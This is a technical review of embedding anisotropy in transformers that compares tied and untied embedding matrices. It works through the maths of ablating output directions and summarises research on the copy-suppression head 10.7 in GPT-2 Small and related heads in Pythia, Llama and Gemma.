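A set of vectors is anisotropic if they crowd into a few directions instead of spreading out evenly. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reports that earlier work linked anisotropy to training with tied weights, rare tokens, and attention itself. It also warns that some of the conclusions depend on fragile measures. Recent results seem to conflict on whether tying reduces or increases anisotropy, but much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different vectors.

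Guha calculated the cosine between every pair of input embeddings in 45 models, then summarized each model by the mean plus two standard deviations of those cosines. Random vectors would score about 2/√d, where d is the embedding width, or 0.04 at a width of 2,048. Fourteen models scored above 0.2 and all the others scored below 0.1. Nearly all the high-scoring models are tied. For example, the tied Qwen3-4B scored 0.21, while the untied Qwen3-8B scored 0.06.

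Small models are more often tied, but size doesn't fully explain the difference in scores. Llama 3.2 1B, which is tied, scored 0.28, while TinyLlama, which is untied and has the same width, scored 0.06. Tying doesn't fully explain the difference either, since Gemma 3 27B is tied and scored only 0.07. Guha also mentions untied models with high scores. These are probably OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, although Shravan lists GPT-OSS-120B as tied.

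Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, got what looks like the opposite result. They trained small OLMo-style models at three sizes, each with and without tying, and measured the output matrix. One of their measures was the mean cosine between rows. Another was the effective rank, which depends on the matrix's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches space along d perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives fractions p_k, and the effective rank as a share of its maximum is

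exp(−Σ p_k log p_k) / d

This is 100% if all singular values are equal and 88% if there are two, 3 and 1. It falls towards 1/d as one singular value grows much larger than the rest.

| Parameters outside the embeddings | Mean cosine, tied / untied | Effective rank, tied / untied | Loss, tied / untied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.87 / 0.91 | 56% / 49% | 6.78 / 6.68 |
| 28 million | 0.69 / 0.79 | 81% / 74% | 5.00 / 4.97 |
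| 75 million | 0.56 / 0.66 | 88% / 85% | 4.59 / 4.62 |

At every size, the tied matrix was less crowded than the untied output matrix. Guha compared tied matrices with untied *input* matrices instead. Both results can hold if untied input matrices are the most evenly spread, untied output matrices are the most crowded, and tied matrices fall in between. This order would fit the gradients, because the shared matrix serves as both input and output matrix, but the output role dominates. Guha also observed that the cosines in tied models follow the pattern of untied output matrices. Neither study reports all three matrices for models that differ only in tying, so this order is a guess.

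An untied output matrix could also look crowded without any effect on the model's predictions. If all rows have length one, their mean cosine, counting each row's cosine with itself, equals the squared length of the average row. A high mean cosine therefore means that the rows share a large component. This component doesn't affect an untied model's predictions, but in a tied model it also shifts the inputs, so training may be more likely to limit it. Kulkarni and colleagues did not subtract the average row before calculating their cosines. Subtracting it would show how much of the difference between tied and untied models comes from the shared component.

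Scale and training settings matter too. Kulkarni and colleagues used models with widths between 64 and 768, far smaller than most of Guha's. In a larger set of 108 models, they found that larger batches and stronger weight decay (which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero) raise the effective rank. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80%. Tying changed it by only 3 to 7 percentage points. A difference in anisotropy between two model families is therefore weak evidence about tying if their training recipes differ.

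The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models by anisotropy. Shravan examined the input matrices of six models and found that the average row of GPT-OSS-120B has a length of 22, while the next longest, in SmolLM2-135M, has a length of 2.2. By this measure, GPT-OSS-120B is by far the most anisotropic, but its mean cosine is only 0.05, compared with 0.45 for SmolLM2-135M. The two measures can disagree because a few very long rows can dominate the average row, while cosines ignore length.

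Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, identified a set of transformers that are not anisotropic. Lopardo and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the untied Pythia models have less anisotropic representations than tied models. These representations are the vectors a model computes while processing text, and their geometry can be very different from that of the rows of an embedding or output matrix. In Kulkarni and colleagues' models, the final-layer vectors had low cosines and varied little from model to model, even though the output matrices varied widely. Pythia's representations can therefore be less anisotropic even if untied models have more crowded output matrices.

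But the Pythia result doesn't isolate the effect of tying, because Pythia also differs from GPT-2 in other ways, including its training data and how it arranges attention. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the effective rank of Pythia-14M's output matrix dropped sharply near the end of training. This didn't happen in an untied OLMo model they built to the same specification, except that its attention and feed-forward parts ran one after the other instead of in parallel.

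Godey, Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argue in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that attention itself causes anisotropic representations. If Machina and Mercer are right about Pythia, attention doesn't make strong anisotropy unavoidable, but it could still contribute to anisotropy in both tied and untied models.

### The cost of learning a separate input matrix

An untied model doesn't necessarily predict text better than a tied one, even if tying is a compromise between two jobs. In *Leviathan*, Batley and Saha (2026) trained a tied model with 407 million parameters and an untied one with the same layers and 611 million parameters. After 8.4 billion tokens, the tied model had the lower validation loss, 2.784 against 2.801. The untied model's loss had been 0.178 higher early in training, so it had nearly caught up and might have overtaken the tied model with more data.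 Batley and Saha trained each model only once, and they used a vocabulary of 200,376 tokens, which makes a second matrix especially large.

Batley and Saha's own design, Leviathan, also has a separate output matrix, but it replaces the input table with a small learned function that builds each token's vector from shared parts. It reached a loss of 2.724 with only 409 million parameters, so the separate output matrix didn't hold the ordinary untied model back. The more likely problem is the separate input table, where each of the 200,000 rows is trained only when its token occurs. A compact input isn't enough by itself, though. When Batley and Saha compressed the input table with a simple linear method and kept the separate output matrix, the loss was 2.807.

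Shravan's results support the same conclusion. His models compute each input vector from the token's spelling and have a separate output matrix. Their validation loss averaged 3.295 over three runs, compared with 3.378 for an ordinary tied model with the same layers. He did not train an ordinary untied model for comparison. Kulkarni and colleagues found that untying slightly lowered the loss at the two smaller model sizes and slightly raised it at the largest. Small untied models can evidently have a very different input geometry without predicting text much better or worse.

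### Geometry shared across models

If the shared matrix is mostly an output matrix, its geometry should resemble that of output matrices in other models. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether models in the same family arrange their tokens alike. They took the same 20,000 tokens from each model, calculated the cosine between every pair, and correlated these cosines across models. This method works even if the models have different widths, because it compares only the relations between tokens.

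The correlations were high throughout the tied GPT-2 family. In the Llama 3 family, the untied models also had high correlations for their output matrices but not for their input matrices. This pattern agrees with Lopardo and colleagues' result and doesn't depend on fitting a map. Gemma 2 had low correlations even though its models are tied, and Lee and colleagues don't explain why.

The agreement in Llama may come partly from training. Shravan reports that Meta trained the 1-billion-parameter model to imitate the output scores of larger Llama 3.1 models, which would encourage a similar output geometry. GPT-2 doesn't have this complication, but all its models are tied, so it doesn't allow a comparison with untied ones.

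Lee and colleagues also found that the shared geometry extends beyond the matrices. They fitted a linear map between the output matrices of two models and used it to transfer steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to encourage or discourage a behaviour. Vectors transferred from the tied Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the untied 8-billion-parameter model usually had effects similar to those of the larger model's own steering vectors. They fitted the map using only output rows, so a tied model's shared matrix can be used as an output matrix for this purpose.

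Input matrices from different models share some local geometry. Lee and colleagues approximated each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and found similar weights across models, including in the input matrices of Llama 3. Shravan looked up the nearest neighbours of 20 words in the input matrices of his six models, after subtracting the average row. In both tied and untied models, many of the neighbours were spelling variants. The closest tokens to "run" were typically "Run" and versions with a space or a full stop in front, while "running" and "runner" were further away. The share of neighbours that were different words was 65% in the untied DeepSeek-V3 and 54% in the untied Qwen3-32B, compared with 64%, 46% and 45% in three tied models. Matching neighbours are therefore weak evidence that two matrices do the same job, since input and output matrices can place the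 same tokens close together but in unrelated directions.

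## What does ablating an output direction remove in each kind of model?

A researcher who wants to ablate the output direction of "cat" can do it in at least four ways:

- Final projection subtracts the direction from the residual stream once, after the last layer.
- Full projection subtracts it at every layer and every text position.
- A row edit changes or deletes the row for "cat" in one matrix.
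- A writer edit removes the direction from every matrix that adds something to the residual stream, including E.

Each of these can bring the logit of "cat" to zero. They differ in their effect on similar tokens and in whether the model can still read "cat" in the text. The table shows what happens to an ablated token t and its neighbours (tokens with similar vectors) if the final gain is the same for every coordinate. These effects are derived from the formulas for the residual stream and the logits, not measured.

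| Edit | Logit of t | Neighbours' logits | Input vector of t, untied | Input vector of t, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final projection | zero | fall if the logit of t was positive | unchanged | unchanged |
| Full projection | zero | change directly and through the layers | almost unchanged | zero |
| Deleting the output row | zero | keep their values | unchanged | zero, unless the output has its own copy |
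| Writer edit | zero | same as full projection | almost unchanged | zero |

### Projection after the last layer

Final projection replaces h with h − (h · û) û, where û is u_t scaled to length one. With equal gains, the new logit of any token s is

z_s′ = (r / r′) (z_s − z_t (u_s · u_t) / ‖u_t‖²)

where r and r′ are the normalization scales before and after the edit. Leave the factor r / r′ aside for now. For t itself the bracket is zero. A neighbour whose row has the same length as u_t and a cosine of 0.6 with it loses 60% of z_t. If "cat" had a logit of 10 and "cats" had 8, they end up at 0 and 2.

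A logit of zero isn't necessarily low. If z_t was −5, the projection raises it to zero and raises the neighbours' logits too. In an untied model, what the projection removes also depends on how the output rows were centred. Subtracting the average output row from every row first solves both problems. The logits then average zero in every context, so the projection gives t an average logit, which normally means a very low probability.

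Dang and Ngo (2026) derived the general version of this formula, for any direction and gain, in *Centered Ablation*. The edit subtracts a fixed pattern over the vocabulary, U(g ⊙ û), multiplied by a number that depends on how well h lines up with û. Across eight models, the formula correctly predicted the first token after the edit for 96.1% of prompts. They also point out that attention in the last layer takes its input from the previous layer, so an edit after the last layer never reaches attention. The model therefore processes the text as before, whether or not its embeddings are tied.

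If the gains are unequal, projecting out u_t doesn't bring the logit exactly to zero, and the researcher has to project out g ⊙ u_t instead. The researcher can also project after the normalization, immediately before U. *HeadEdit* (2026) does this with a small set of directions and shows that it is equivalent to temporarily changing U. For a single direction, every row u_s loses its component along û while the edit is active. E keeps its values, even in a tied model.

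Tying still makes a small difference to final projection, because the current token's input vector is one of the terms in h. If that token is t, h contains e_t. In a tied model, e_t points along û, so the projection also removes the forced preference for repeating t. In an untied model, e_t typically has almost no component along û.

Because of its effect on neighbours, u_t may not be the best direction for changing one token's logit. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this question for edits to single neurons. The update that comes closest to changing one logit and no others points along (UᵀU)⁻¹u_t, which avoids directions that many rows share. In the earlier example with the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3) for "in", "New" and "York", this direction for "New" is (9, 1). A push along (1, 1) that raises "New" by 1 also raises "in"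 by 0.5 and "York" by 1.5. Achieving the same increase along (9, 1) raises "in" by 0.9 and "York" by 0.3, which reduces the sum of the squared unwanted changes from 2.5 to 0.9.

Tying affects this direction too. In a tied model, its dot product with e_t is e_tᵀ(EᵀE)⁻¹e_t, which is always positive, so projecting the direction out of the input removes part of e_t. For "New", it would remove 61% of e_t's squared length.

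### Projection at every layer

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) projected a direction out of the residual stream before and after the attention part of every layer, at every position. That direction came from comparing prompts, so unlike an output direction in a tied model, it had no built-in relation to any token's input vector.

The first projection acts on the bare input vectors, before any layer has read them:

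e_s′ = e_s − (e_s · û) û

Ablating û removes a share of a vector's squared length equal to the square of the vector's cosine with û. The losses below ignore the final gain. The untied example uses a cosine of 0.012, the mean that Lopardo and colleagues measured between the input and output vectors of the untied OLMo-1B.

| Input vector | Cosine with û | Squared length lost | Length kept |
|---|---|---|---|
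| t in a tied model | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| a neighbour of t in a tied model | 0.6 | 36% | 80% |
| t in an untied model | 0.012 | 0.014% | 99.99% |

The last row describes a token whose cosine equals the mean. The average loss over all tokens is probably somewhat larger, because it depends on the squared cosines, and even random directions in 2,048 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 0.05%. Both losses are tiny compared with the loss in the tied case.

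Most current models normalize the residual stream before each attention or MLP block. This restores the neighbour's vector to its usual size, but the vector still points about 37 degrees away from its original direction. Normalization can't restore a zero vector. If the first layer has no bias terms, the position of "cat" then sends nothing to later positions in that layer, and its own attention spreads evenly over every position it can attend to. GPT-2 also adds a position vector, so its first layer would still receive most of that vector. The zero vector still distinguishes "cat" from every other token, but the layers weren't trained to use it.

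Ablation removes only part of the input vector if the gains are unequal and the researcher projects out the exact output direction, g ⊙ u_t. In the earlier example with g = (1, 3), this direction has a cosine of 0.894 with the input vector, so 20% of the squared length survives. Normalization then scales this remainder up to full size, so the first layer receives a strong vector pointing in the wrong direction instead of a zero vector.

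Suppose the prompt is "The cat sat. The" and the model should continue with "cat". Full projection prevents an untied model from using u_cat to output "cat", but the model can still read the first "cat". In a tied model, full projection impairs both. It may also affect a tied model on a prompt that mentions only "kitten", if the vector for "kitten" is close to the one for "cat". A larger performance drop in a tied model is therefore not evidence that it relies more on the output direction to make predictions.

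### Restricting the layers and positions

A researcher can start the projection after layer k instead of at the input. The first k layers then read the token normally, and attention can carry information about it to other positions. At the token's own position, the residual stream is now e_t + w, where w is the sum of what those layers have added. If w is at right angles to e_t and m times as long, the projection in a tied model removes this share of the squared length:

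1 / (1 + m²)

This share is 100% before the first layer, when m = 0, but 50% for m = 1, 10% for m = 3 and 1% for m = 10. In an untied model it is close to zero throughout, so the difference between the two kinds of model shrinks as the layers add more. Later layers may not depend on what remains of e_t if earlier ones have copied the token's identity into other directions, as experiments on GPT-2 suggest they do. If k is the last layer, only the final projection remains, so the edit doesn't affect reading at all.

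Projecting after one middle layer only is a weaker edit than projecting from that layer onwards, because later layers can write along û again.

Restricting the edit to certain positions helps for a different reason. In "The cat sat. The", the model predicts the answer at the second "The". If the researcher projects out u_cat only there, the model processes "cat" normally at its own position, and the only input vector the edit directly changes is the one for "The". In a tied model, that vector loses only its normally small overlap with the vector for "cat". The edit still removes whatever attention has brought to the answer position along û, but that also happens in an untied model.

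This protection fails if the token at the answer position is t itself, as in a repetition task. It can also fail during generation. If a tied model writes "cat" and the researcher projects out û at every new position from the first layer on, the model can't read the word it has just written. Projecting only in late layers and only at the answer position removes mainly the part of h that the layers wrote along û to predict t.

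### Editing one row

Setting u_t to zero in an untied model makes z_t zero in every context. The other logits for the current prediction don't change, because their rows, h and r stay the same. This includes the logits of neighbours, which a projection would lower. Setting e_t to zero makes t unreadable but leaves its output row intact, so the model can still predict "cat" from other evidence.

A tied model uses the same row for token t's input and output vectors. Deleting that row sets the logit of t to zero and makes the token unreadable as input, as full projection does. Unlike full projection, it leaves the neighbours' input vectors unchanged, so their logits change only if t occurs in the text. To edit only the input or only the output, the researcher first has to give the output its own copy of the matrix.

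An edit can also remove only part of an output row. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) took the output row u_t of a token t and subtracted its projection onto the span of its nearest neighbours' rows. If P is the matrix that projects onto that span, the new row is u_t − P u_t. Moving the final hidden state along a neighbour's row then no longer raises the logit of t. In the untied Pythia-410M, this edit stopped the model from acquiring a preference for t indirectly through its neighbours. Perplexity on neutral text stayed at 24.4, as expected when every other row is unchanged. Subtracting the projection onto a random subspace of the same dimension didn't stop the preference. The targeted edit also shortens the row, so this experiment alone can't fully separate the effect of removing the overlap from the effect of shortening the row.

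Madl also applied the edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has tied embeddings. In that model, the edited row is also the token's input vector, unless the input and output use separate copies.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) edits token vectors in the input embedding matrix E to erase knowledge of a concept. It does not edit U because early experiments showed that even small changes to U severely degraded the generated text. The models it tests include Gemma, which has tied embeddings, so editing E alone requires a second copy of the matrix.

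### Editing every matrix that writes to the stream

Instead of intervening while the model runs, a researcher can change the weights so that nothing ever writes along û. For a matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream, the edit is

W′ = W − û ûᵀ W

Arditi and colleagues list the matrices to modify: the embedding matrix, any position embeddings, and the output matrices of every attention and feed-forward layer. The output biases need the same treatment. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) gives the same list of matrices.

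If none of the terms summed in the residual stream has a component along û, the stream has none at any layer. Arditi and colleagues therefore treat the edit as equivalent to full projection. It also damages the input in the same way, because every row of E loses its component along û, so a tied model's vector for t becomes zero.

In a tied model, however, the edit to E also changes U if the software stores the two as one matrix. Each output row becomes u_s − (u_s · û) û, and its logit changes from z_s to

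z_s − (u_s · û) (g ⊙ û) · h / r

If the gains are equal, g ⊙ û is a multiple of û. Since h no longer has a component along û, the extra term is zero, and editing U as well changes nothing. If the gains are unequal, editing U as well can change every logit. For example, if g = (1, 3), u_t = (1, 1) and h = (1, −1), then h is at right angles to u_t and r = 1. Editing only the writers gives t a logit of −2 and a neighbour with the row (1, 0) a logit of 1. Editing U too raises these logits to 0 and 2.

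A researcher can avoid this by folding the gain into a separate copy of U and taking the direction from that copy. Editing the folded matrix then changes nothing, whatever the gains were. In a model with LayerNorm, each row of the copy must also have mean zero. Otherwise, subtracting the mean from h can put back a component along û.

Leaving E out of the writer edit leaves the input vectors unchanged but introduces another difference between tied and untied models. Suppose a researcher removes û from every layer's output matrices and biases but not from E, in a model without position vectors. The only remaining component along û comes from the current token x, so with equal gains the logit of t is proportional to e_x · u_t. This is the direct-path score, so a tied model keeps some tendency to repeat t, the token the edit was meant to suppress.

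Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, used a partial version of this edit. They averaged the normalized output rows of a set of capitals, continents and chemical elements, then removed half of the component along that average from the attention and feed-forward output matrices of every layer, but didn't edit E. On 1,778 prompts, the target's log-probability fell by an average of 3.01 nats in Llama-3.2-3B (tied) and 3.43 in Llama-3-8B (untied). A fall of 3 nats divides the probability by about 20. Using random directions instead changed the log-probability by at most 0.02 nats on average.

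The two Llama models gave similar results, as one would expect if E stays intact, although they also differ in size. Results varied much more among untied models. One version of OLMo-2-7B fell by only 0.03 nats, and Ruscio and Thompson found nothing in the changes to its output matrix that explained this.

They also tested the edit on Pythia-410M, splitting the direction into a part within the 50 directions to which the output matrix responds most strongly and a part outside them. Removing half of the inside part lowered the targets by 3.0 to 3.6 nats but doubled or tripled perplexity on other text. Removing the outside part lowered them by 1.3 to 1.5 nats without measurably raising that perplexity. This fits the formula for neighbours, since removing a direction that many output rows share changes many logits at once.

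### The side effect of the normalization scale

The factor r / r′ rescales every logit, including those of tokens unrelated to t. If κ is the cosine between h and û, a projection leaves ‖h‖²(1 − κ²) of the squared length, so

r / r′ = 1 / √(1 − κ²)

apart from the tiny constant ε. A projection can't lengthen h, so this factor is never below 1. It is 1.005 for κ = 0.1, 1.05 for κ = 0.3 and 1.25 for κ = 0.6.

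In the earlier example, ablation lowered the logits of "cat" and "cats" from 10 and 8 to 0 and 2. If we add an unrelated token with a logit of 7 and a row at right angles to u_cat, rescaling with κ = 0.6 makes the three logits 0, 2.5 and 8.75. The unrelated token's logit rises even though the edit removed nothing that contributed to it. The rescaling makes the model more confident, so measurements of probabilities or the loss will include this effect.

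Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they ablated attention heads. They split the change in a logit into two parts, which in the notation used here is

Δz = (r / r′ − 1) z + (r / r′) Δz_direct

where z is the old logit and Δz_direct is the change in what the head itself contributes. Replacing a head's output need not shorten the residual stream, but it usually does. For one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the scale fell in about 91% of cases when they substituted the head's output from other text, and in all cases when they set it to zero. They estimate that the scale may account for 30% of the apparent recovery after such ablations.

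To isolate the side effect, a researcher can record r in the unedited run and use it again in the edited one:

z_s,fixed = (g ⊙ u_s) · h′ / r

In the example, this gives 0, 2 and 7, and the rest of the change is due to the scale. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for single neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. For 100 random neurons, the effect on the loss was about the same with and without a fixed scale, but a few special neurons affected the loss largely by changing the scale.

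The fixed-scale result isn't a more accurate prediction of what the edited model will do. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared fixed-scale estimates for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small with the true direct effects. The average error was 49% of the average effect. The error was zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. Folding the gain into other weights doesn't remove the error, because the division by r remains.

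Fixing the final normalization scale is enough for final projection. Full projection and writer edits also change the scale at every earlier normalization, so the researcher has to fix those scales too. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) froze normalization while ablating attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which made the heads that took over the ablated heads' function stand out more.

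In a tied model, fixing the first layer's scale keeps a shortened neighbour at 80% of its original length and stops normalization from enlarging what is left of e_t. But it can't restore the token's input vector. If e_t has become zero, e_t stays zero at any scale.

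## Does GPT-2 rely on the overlap between its input and output vectors?

Tying makes a token's input embedding and output direction overlap, but later layers don't have to use that overlap. They could instead rely on a copy of the token's identity in other directions. McDougall and colleagues examined this most closely in GPT-2 Small, a tied model with 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors. They focused on a single attention head, but also tested whether the model needs its raw input embeddings after the first layer.

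### The effective embedding

In a tied model, the raw input embedding of "cat" can also serve as a prediction of "cat". According to *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a forum discussion, scoring GPT-2's input embeddings directly against its output matrix almost always ranks the same token first. In GPT-Neo 125M, which is also tied, the token with the longest vector always ranks first instead, because all rows of the embedding matrix share a large offset. The mean of the rows has a length of 11, while the average length of a row is 11.4.

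Earlier studies of GPT-2 Small, including *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), had found that the first layer's feed-forward part often matters more than E when a later computation needs to know the input token. One participant in the forum discussion reported that removing this part ruins GPT-2's performance, while removing any other feed-forward part does not. McDougall and colleagues therefore represent each token by its effective embedding,

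f_t = MLP₀(e_t)

where MLP₀ is the first feed-forward part. Normally its input also includes information that attention has brought from other positions. They leave attention out, so f_t depends only on the token. MLP₀ is nonlinear, so f_t doesn't have to point in the same direction as e_t, even in a tied model.

### Deleting the raw embedding

After the first layer, the residual stream at a token x is

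h = e_x + position vector + a_1 + m_1

McDougall and colleagues subtracted e_x at this point and let the remaining layers run as usual. They measured the loss on the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. The average loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model did very slightly better without its raw embeddings.

The result suggests that GPT-2's last 11 layers and its unembedding hardly need the input embeddings. It doesn't show that GPT-2 can do without them, because the first layer reads e_x before it is subtracted. The tuned-lens results don't bear on this, because they don't show whether a model uses its early vectors. Subtracting e_x also removes the direct path's preference for repeating the current token, which might explain the small improvement, but nobody has tested this.

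Subtracting a vector is also different from projecting out its direction. If the first layer has added 0.5 e_x to the stream, subtracting e_x leaves 0.5 e_x behind, while projecting removes the whole component along e_x. The deletion test therefore shows that GPT-2 doesn't need the original embedding, but later layers might still use its direction. An average over all tokens could also hide a few that do depend on the raw embedding.

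### How copy suppression works

The head that McDougall and colleagues studied is head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero). Its main job is copy suppression. For "All's fair in love and", this works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict "love" again, so the residual stream at "and" has a large component along u_love.
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that points against u_love, which lowers the logit of "love" and makes "war" more likely.

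An attention head decides where to attend by computing a query from the current position and a key from each position up to and including it. The larger the dot product of query and key, the more attention that position gets. In step 2, the output direction supplies the query and the effective embedding supplies the key. If the token t is predicted and the token s appeared earlier, the attention score is roughly

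u_tᵀ W f_s

where the matrix W combines the head's learned query and key weights. For copy suppression, this score should be highest when s = t. McDougall and colleagues calculated it for every pair of tokens and found that the matching token came first for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

They made a similar calculation for step 3. For 84.70% of the tokens s in the vocabulary, the logit of s is among the ten that fall the most when the head attends only to s. In real text, the figure was 78.24% for positions to which the head gave more than 10% of its attention.

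### Is the head just matching similar vectors?

Since GPT-2's embeddings are tied, a head could score well on the attention test just by matching similar vectors. To check this, McDougall and colleagues tried other queries and keys. The table shows the median rank of the matching token among about 50,000, where 1 is a perfect match. For comparison, it includes head 3.0, which attends to earlier copies of the current token.

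| Query | Key | Head 10.7 | Head 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| output direction | effective embedding | 1 | 1,937 |
| output direction | raw input embedding | 166 | 3,491 |
| input-side vector | effective embedding | 65 or 79 | 2 |
| input-side vector | raw input embedding | 4,005 or 4,171 | 8,050 or 8,163 |

The input-side vector is either e_t alone or e_t + f_t, which is why those rows have two values for head 10.7. Head 10.7 works best with an output direction as the query, while head 3.0 works best with an input-side vector. Both need the effective embedding as the key. If head 10.7 simply relied on the overlap between u_t and e_t, the raw input embedding should have been a good key for it, but the median rank with that key was only 166.

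u_t and e_t give very different results as queries, even though they come from the same matrix, because TransformerLens centres the output matrix and folds the final gain into it. The processed u_t is closer to the true output direction than the raw row is. In GPT-2, using the raw row instead changes the median rank from 1 to at least 65. Because of this processing, *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) tests both matrices even in tied models.

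### Keeping only the output direction

These calculations use idealized queries and keys. In a real run, the residual stream also contains many other components that could affect the head's attention.

McDougall and colleagues first tested the mechanism on real text by deleting everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that pointed against each token's output direction. They replaced the rest with its average. To measure how much of the head's effect survived, they used

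effect recovered = 1 − D_edit / D_mean

where D_edit is the average KL divergence between the original predictions and those after the edit, and D_mean is the same quantity when the head's whole direct contribution is replaced by its average. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only which tokens the head could use recovered 95.2%, and restricting only what it wrote recovered 81.1%.

The 95.2% result shows that the head mostly acts on tokens the model is already predicting. But that edit kept the head's original attention weights for those tokens, so it doesn't show which part of the residual stream forms the query. To test this, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention score for each earlier token t using only the part of the residual stream along u_t. This recovered only 25% of the effect, which should be compared with 95.2%, not 76.9%, because they didn't change the head's output.

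They then projected onto the space spanned by the output directions of t and similar tokens, such as plurals and capitalized versions, and fitted a scaling factor and a constant for every token in the vocabulary. Together, these two changes raised the result to 61%. The fit has about 100,000 parameters and there are no separate results for the two changes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the output directions of similar tokens.

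Of 6,000 predictions, 57 still differed substantially from the original model's. In 39 of these, the head attended most to a capitalized word. McDougall and colleagues think the projection misses some cases of copy suppression, and that the head isn't performing a different function there.

The authors had not expected the projection to do so badly. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the study, says they had long believed the query was mainly the output direction because all their earlier experiments had suggested it.

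### The perpendicular component

The rest of the query comes from the component of the residual stream at right angles to the output direction. McDougall and colleagues examined it using indirect object identification, a task in which a sentence introduces two people, say John and Mary, and the model should predict "John" as the person Mary gives something to. Heads in layer 9 copy "John" to the final position, and head 10.7 then attends to "John" and partly suppresses it.

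They split the output of two of these layer-9 heads into a part along u_John and a part perpendicular to it. For both heads, the perpendicular part contributed slightly more to head 10.7's preference for attending to "John" over "Mary". Adding more of either part to the query increased the attention to "John". Head 10.7's attention is therefore affected by both the output direction and something else that these layer-9 heads write.

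Nobody knows what the perpendicular part represents. It might contain more general information, for example that the next word is a name. That would fit the trouble with capitalized words. The perpendicular part also spans 767 dimensions, while the output direction spans only one, so a large combined contribution isn't very surprising.

The effective embedding is an imperfect description of the key, too. When McDougall and colleagues kept only the effective embedding part of the key input for important tokens, the median change in attention was −0.09, from an average of 0.21. The median change was smaller, at −0.06, when they instead computed the key input by running the token through every layer before the head, with attention blocked to all other tokens except the start-of-text token. Later layers evidently add to the token's representation even without context.

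### What this means for ablations in GPT-2

Projecting out an output direction before GPT-2's first layer can do a lot of damage, because MLP₀ then computes the effective embedding from an altered input vector. This affects every later head that uses the effective embedding, including head 10.7. The damage shows that the first layer depends on e_t, but not that later layers use its overlap with u_t.

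Starting the projection after the first layer should avoid most of this damage, since GPT-2 no longer needs the raw embedding by then. But the projection also removes anything the first layer has written along u_t, which the deletion test left in place. Measuring how much that matters would require running the projection itself.

A projection just before layer 10 interferes with copy suppression instead. It removes part of the evidence that the model is predicting t, so head 10.7 attends less to earlier copies of t and suppresses t less. If later layers can still write along u_t, the weaker suppression partly offsets the ablation. McDougall and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ablated three heads that copy the correct name. Head 10.7 and another suppressing head, 11.10, accounted for 39% of the compensation by later components.

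None of the effects on copy suppression require tying. An untied model could learn the same match between u_t and f_t, and ablating u_t would then interfere with copy suppression in the same way.

### Evidence from other models

No published study appears to have run the deletion test or the query projections on Gemma, OLMo, Pythia or Llama. Several studies have found token-suppressing heads in these models, but they tested the heads' outputs or attention, not whether the query relies on the output direction.

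McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia and Llama 2, which both have untied embeddings, so the mechanism doesn't depend on a shared matrix. The copy suppression heads in these models were weaker than those in GPT-2 Small. Tying might contribute to the difference, but Pythia was also trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The Llama 2 models are much larger and may spread copy suppression over more heads.

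Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used the test that keeps only copy suppression to classify heads in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. A head qualified if the test recovered more than 10% of its effect, far less than the 76.9% recovered for head 10.7. When scoring other kinds of heads, they represented each token by the state after the first feed-forward part, but they didn't test whether Pythia still needs the raw embedding.

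Pythia would be a good model for that test. Its attention and feed-forward parts run in parallel, so the first feed-forward part receives only the current token's embedding. Its output is therefore exactly f_t in every context, even with attention on.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used the same naming task and found that Pythia models go through a stage early in training when they prefer the wrong name, the one that appears twice. Replacing the first feed-forward part's output at that stage with its output for a prompt without the repetition moved the preference towards the correct name in all five models tested, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Because the raw embedding stayed the same, later layers must have been getting some of their information about the name from f_t. The experiment doesn't show whether they also used e_t, or whether the same is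 true after training.

Dahiya and Blondin found that head 8.9 in the fully trained Pythia-160M gives 93% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. Replacing the head's output with an average reduced the correct name's lead from 3.79 to about 1.13. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) also lists 8.9 as a copy suppression head. In OLMo-1B, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the whole residual stream at the second mention, so that experiment can't isolate the effect of the output direction.

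The closest evidence from Gemma comes from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), which identifies five heads in Gemma 3 12B that help lower the original answer when a prompt is negated. Restoring their outputs to the values from the prompt without negation reversed 21.4% of the shift between the original and the alternative answer, compared with 2.1% for random heads. In Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 29.5% and 12.0%. Gemma 3 has tied embeddings, like GPT-2, but the experiment changes what the heads write, so it doesn't show what makes them attend to the original answer.

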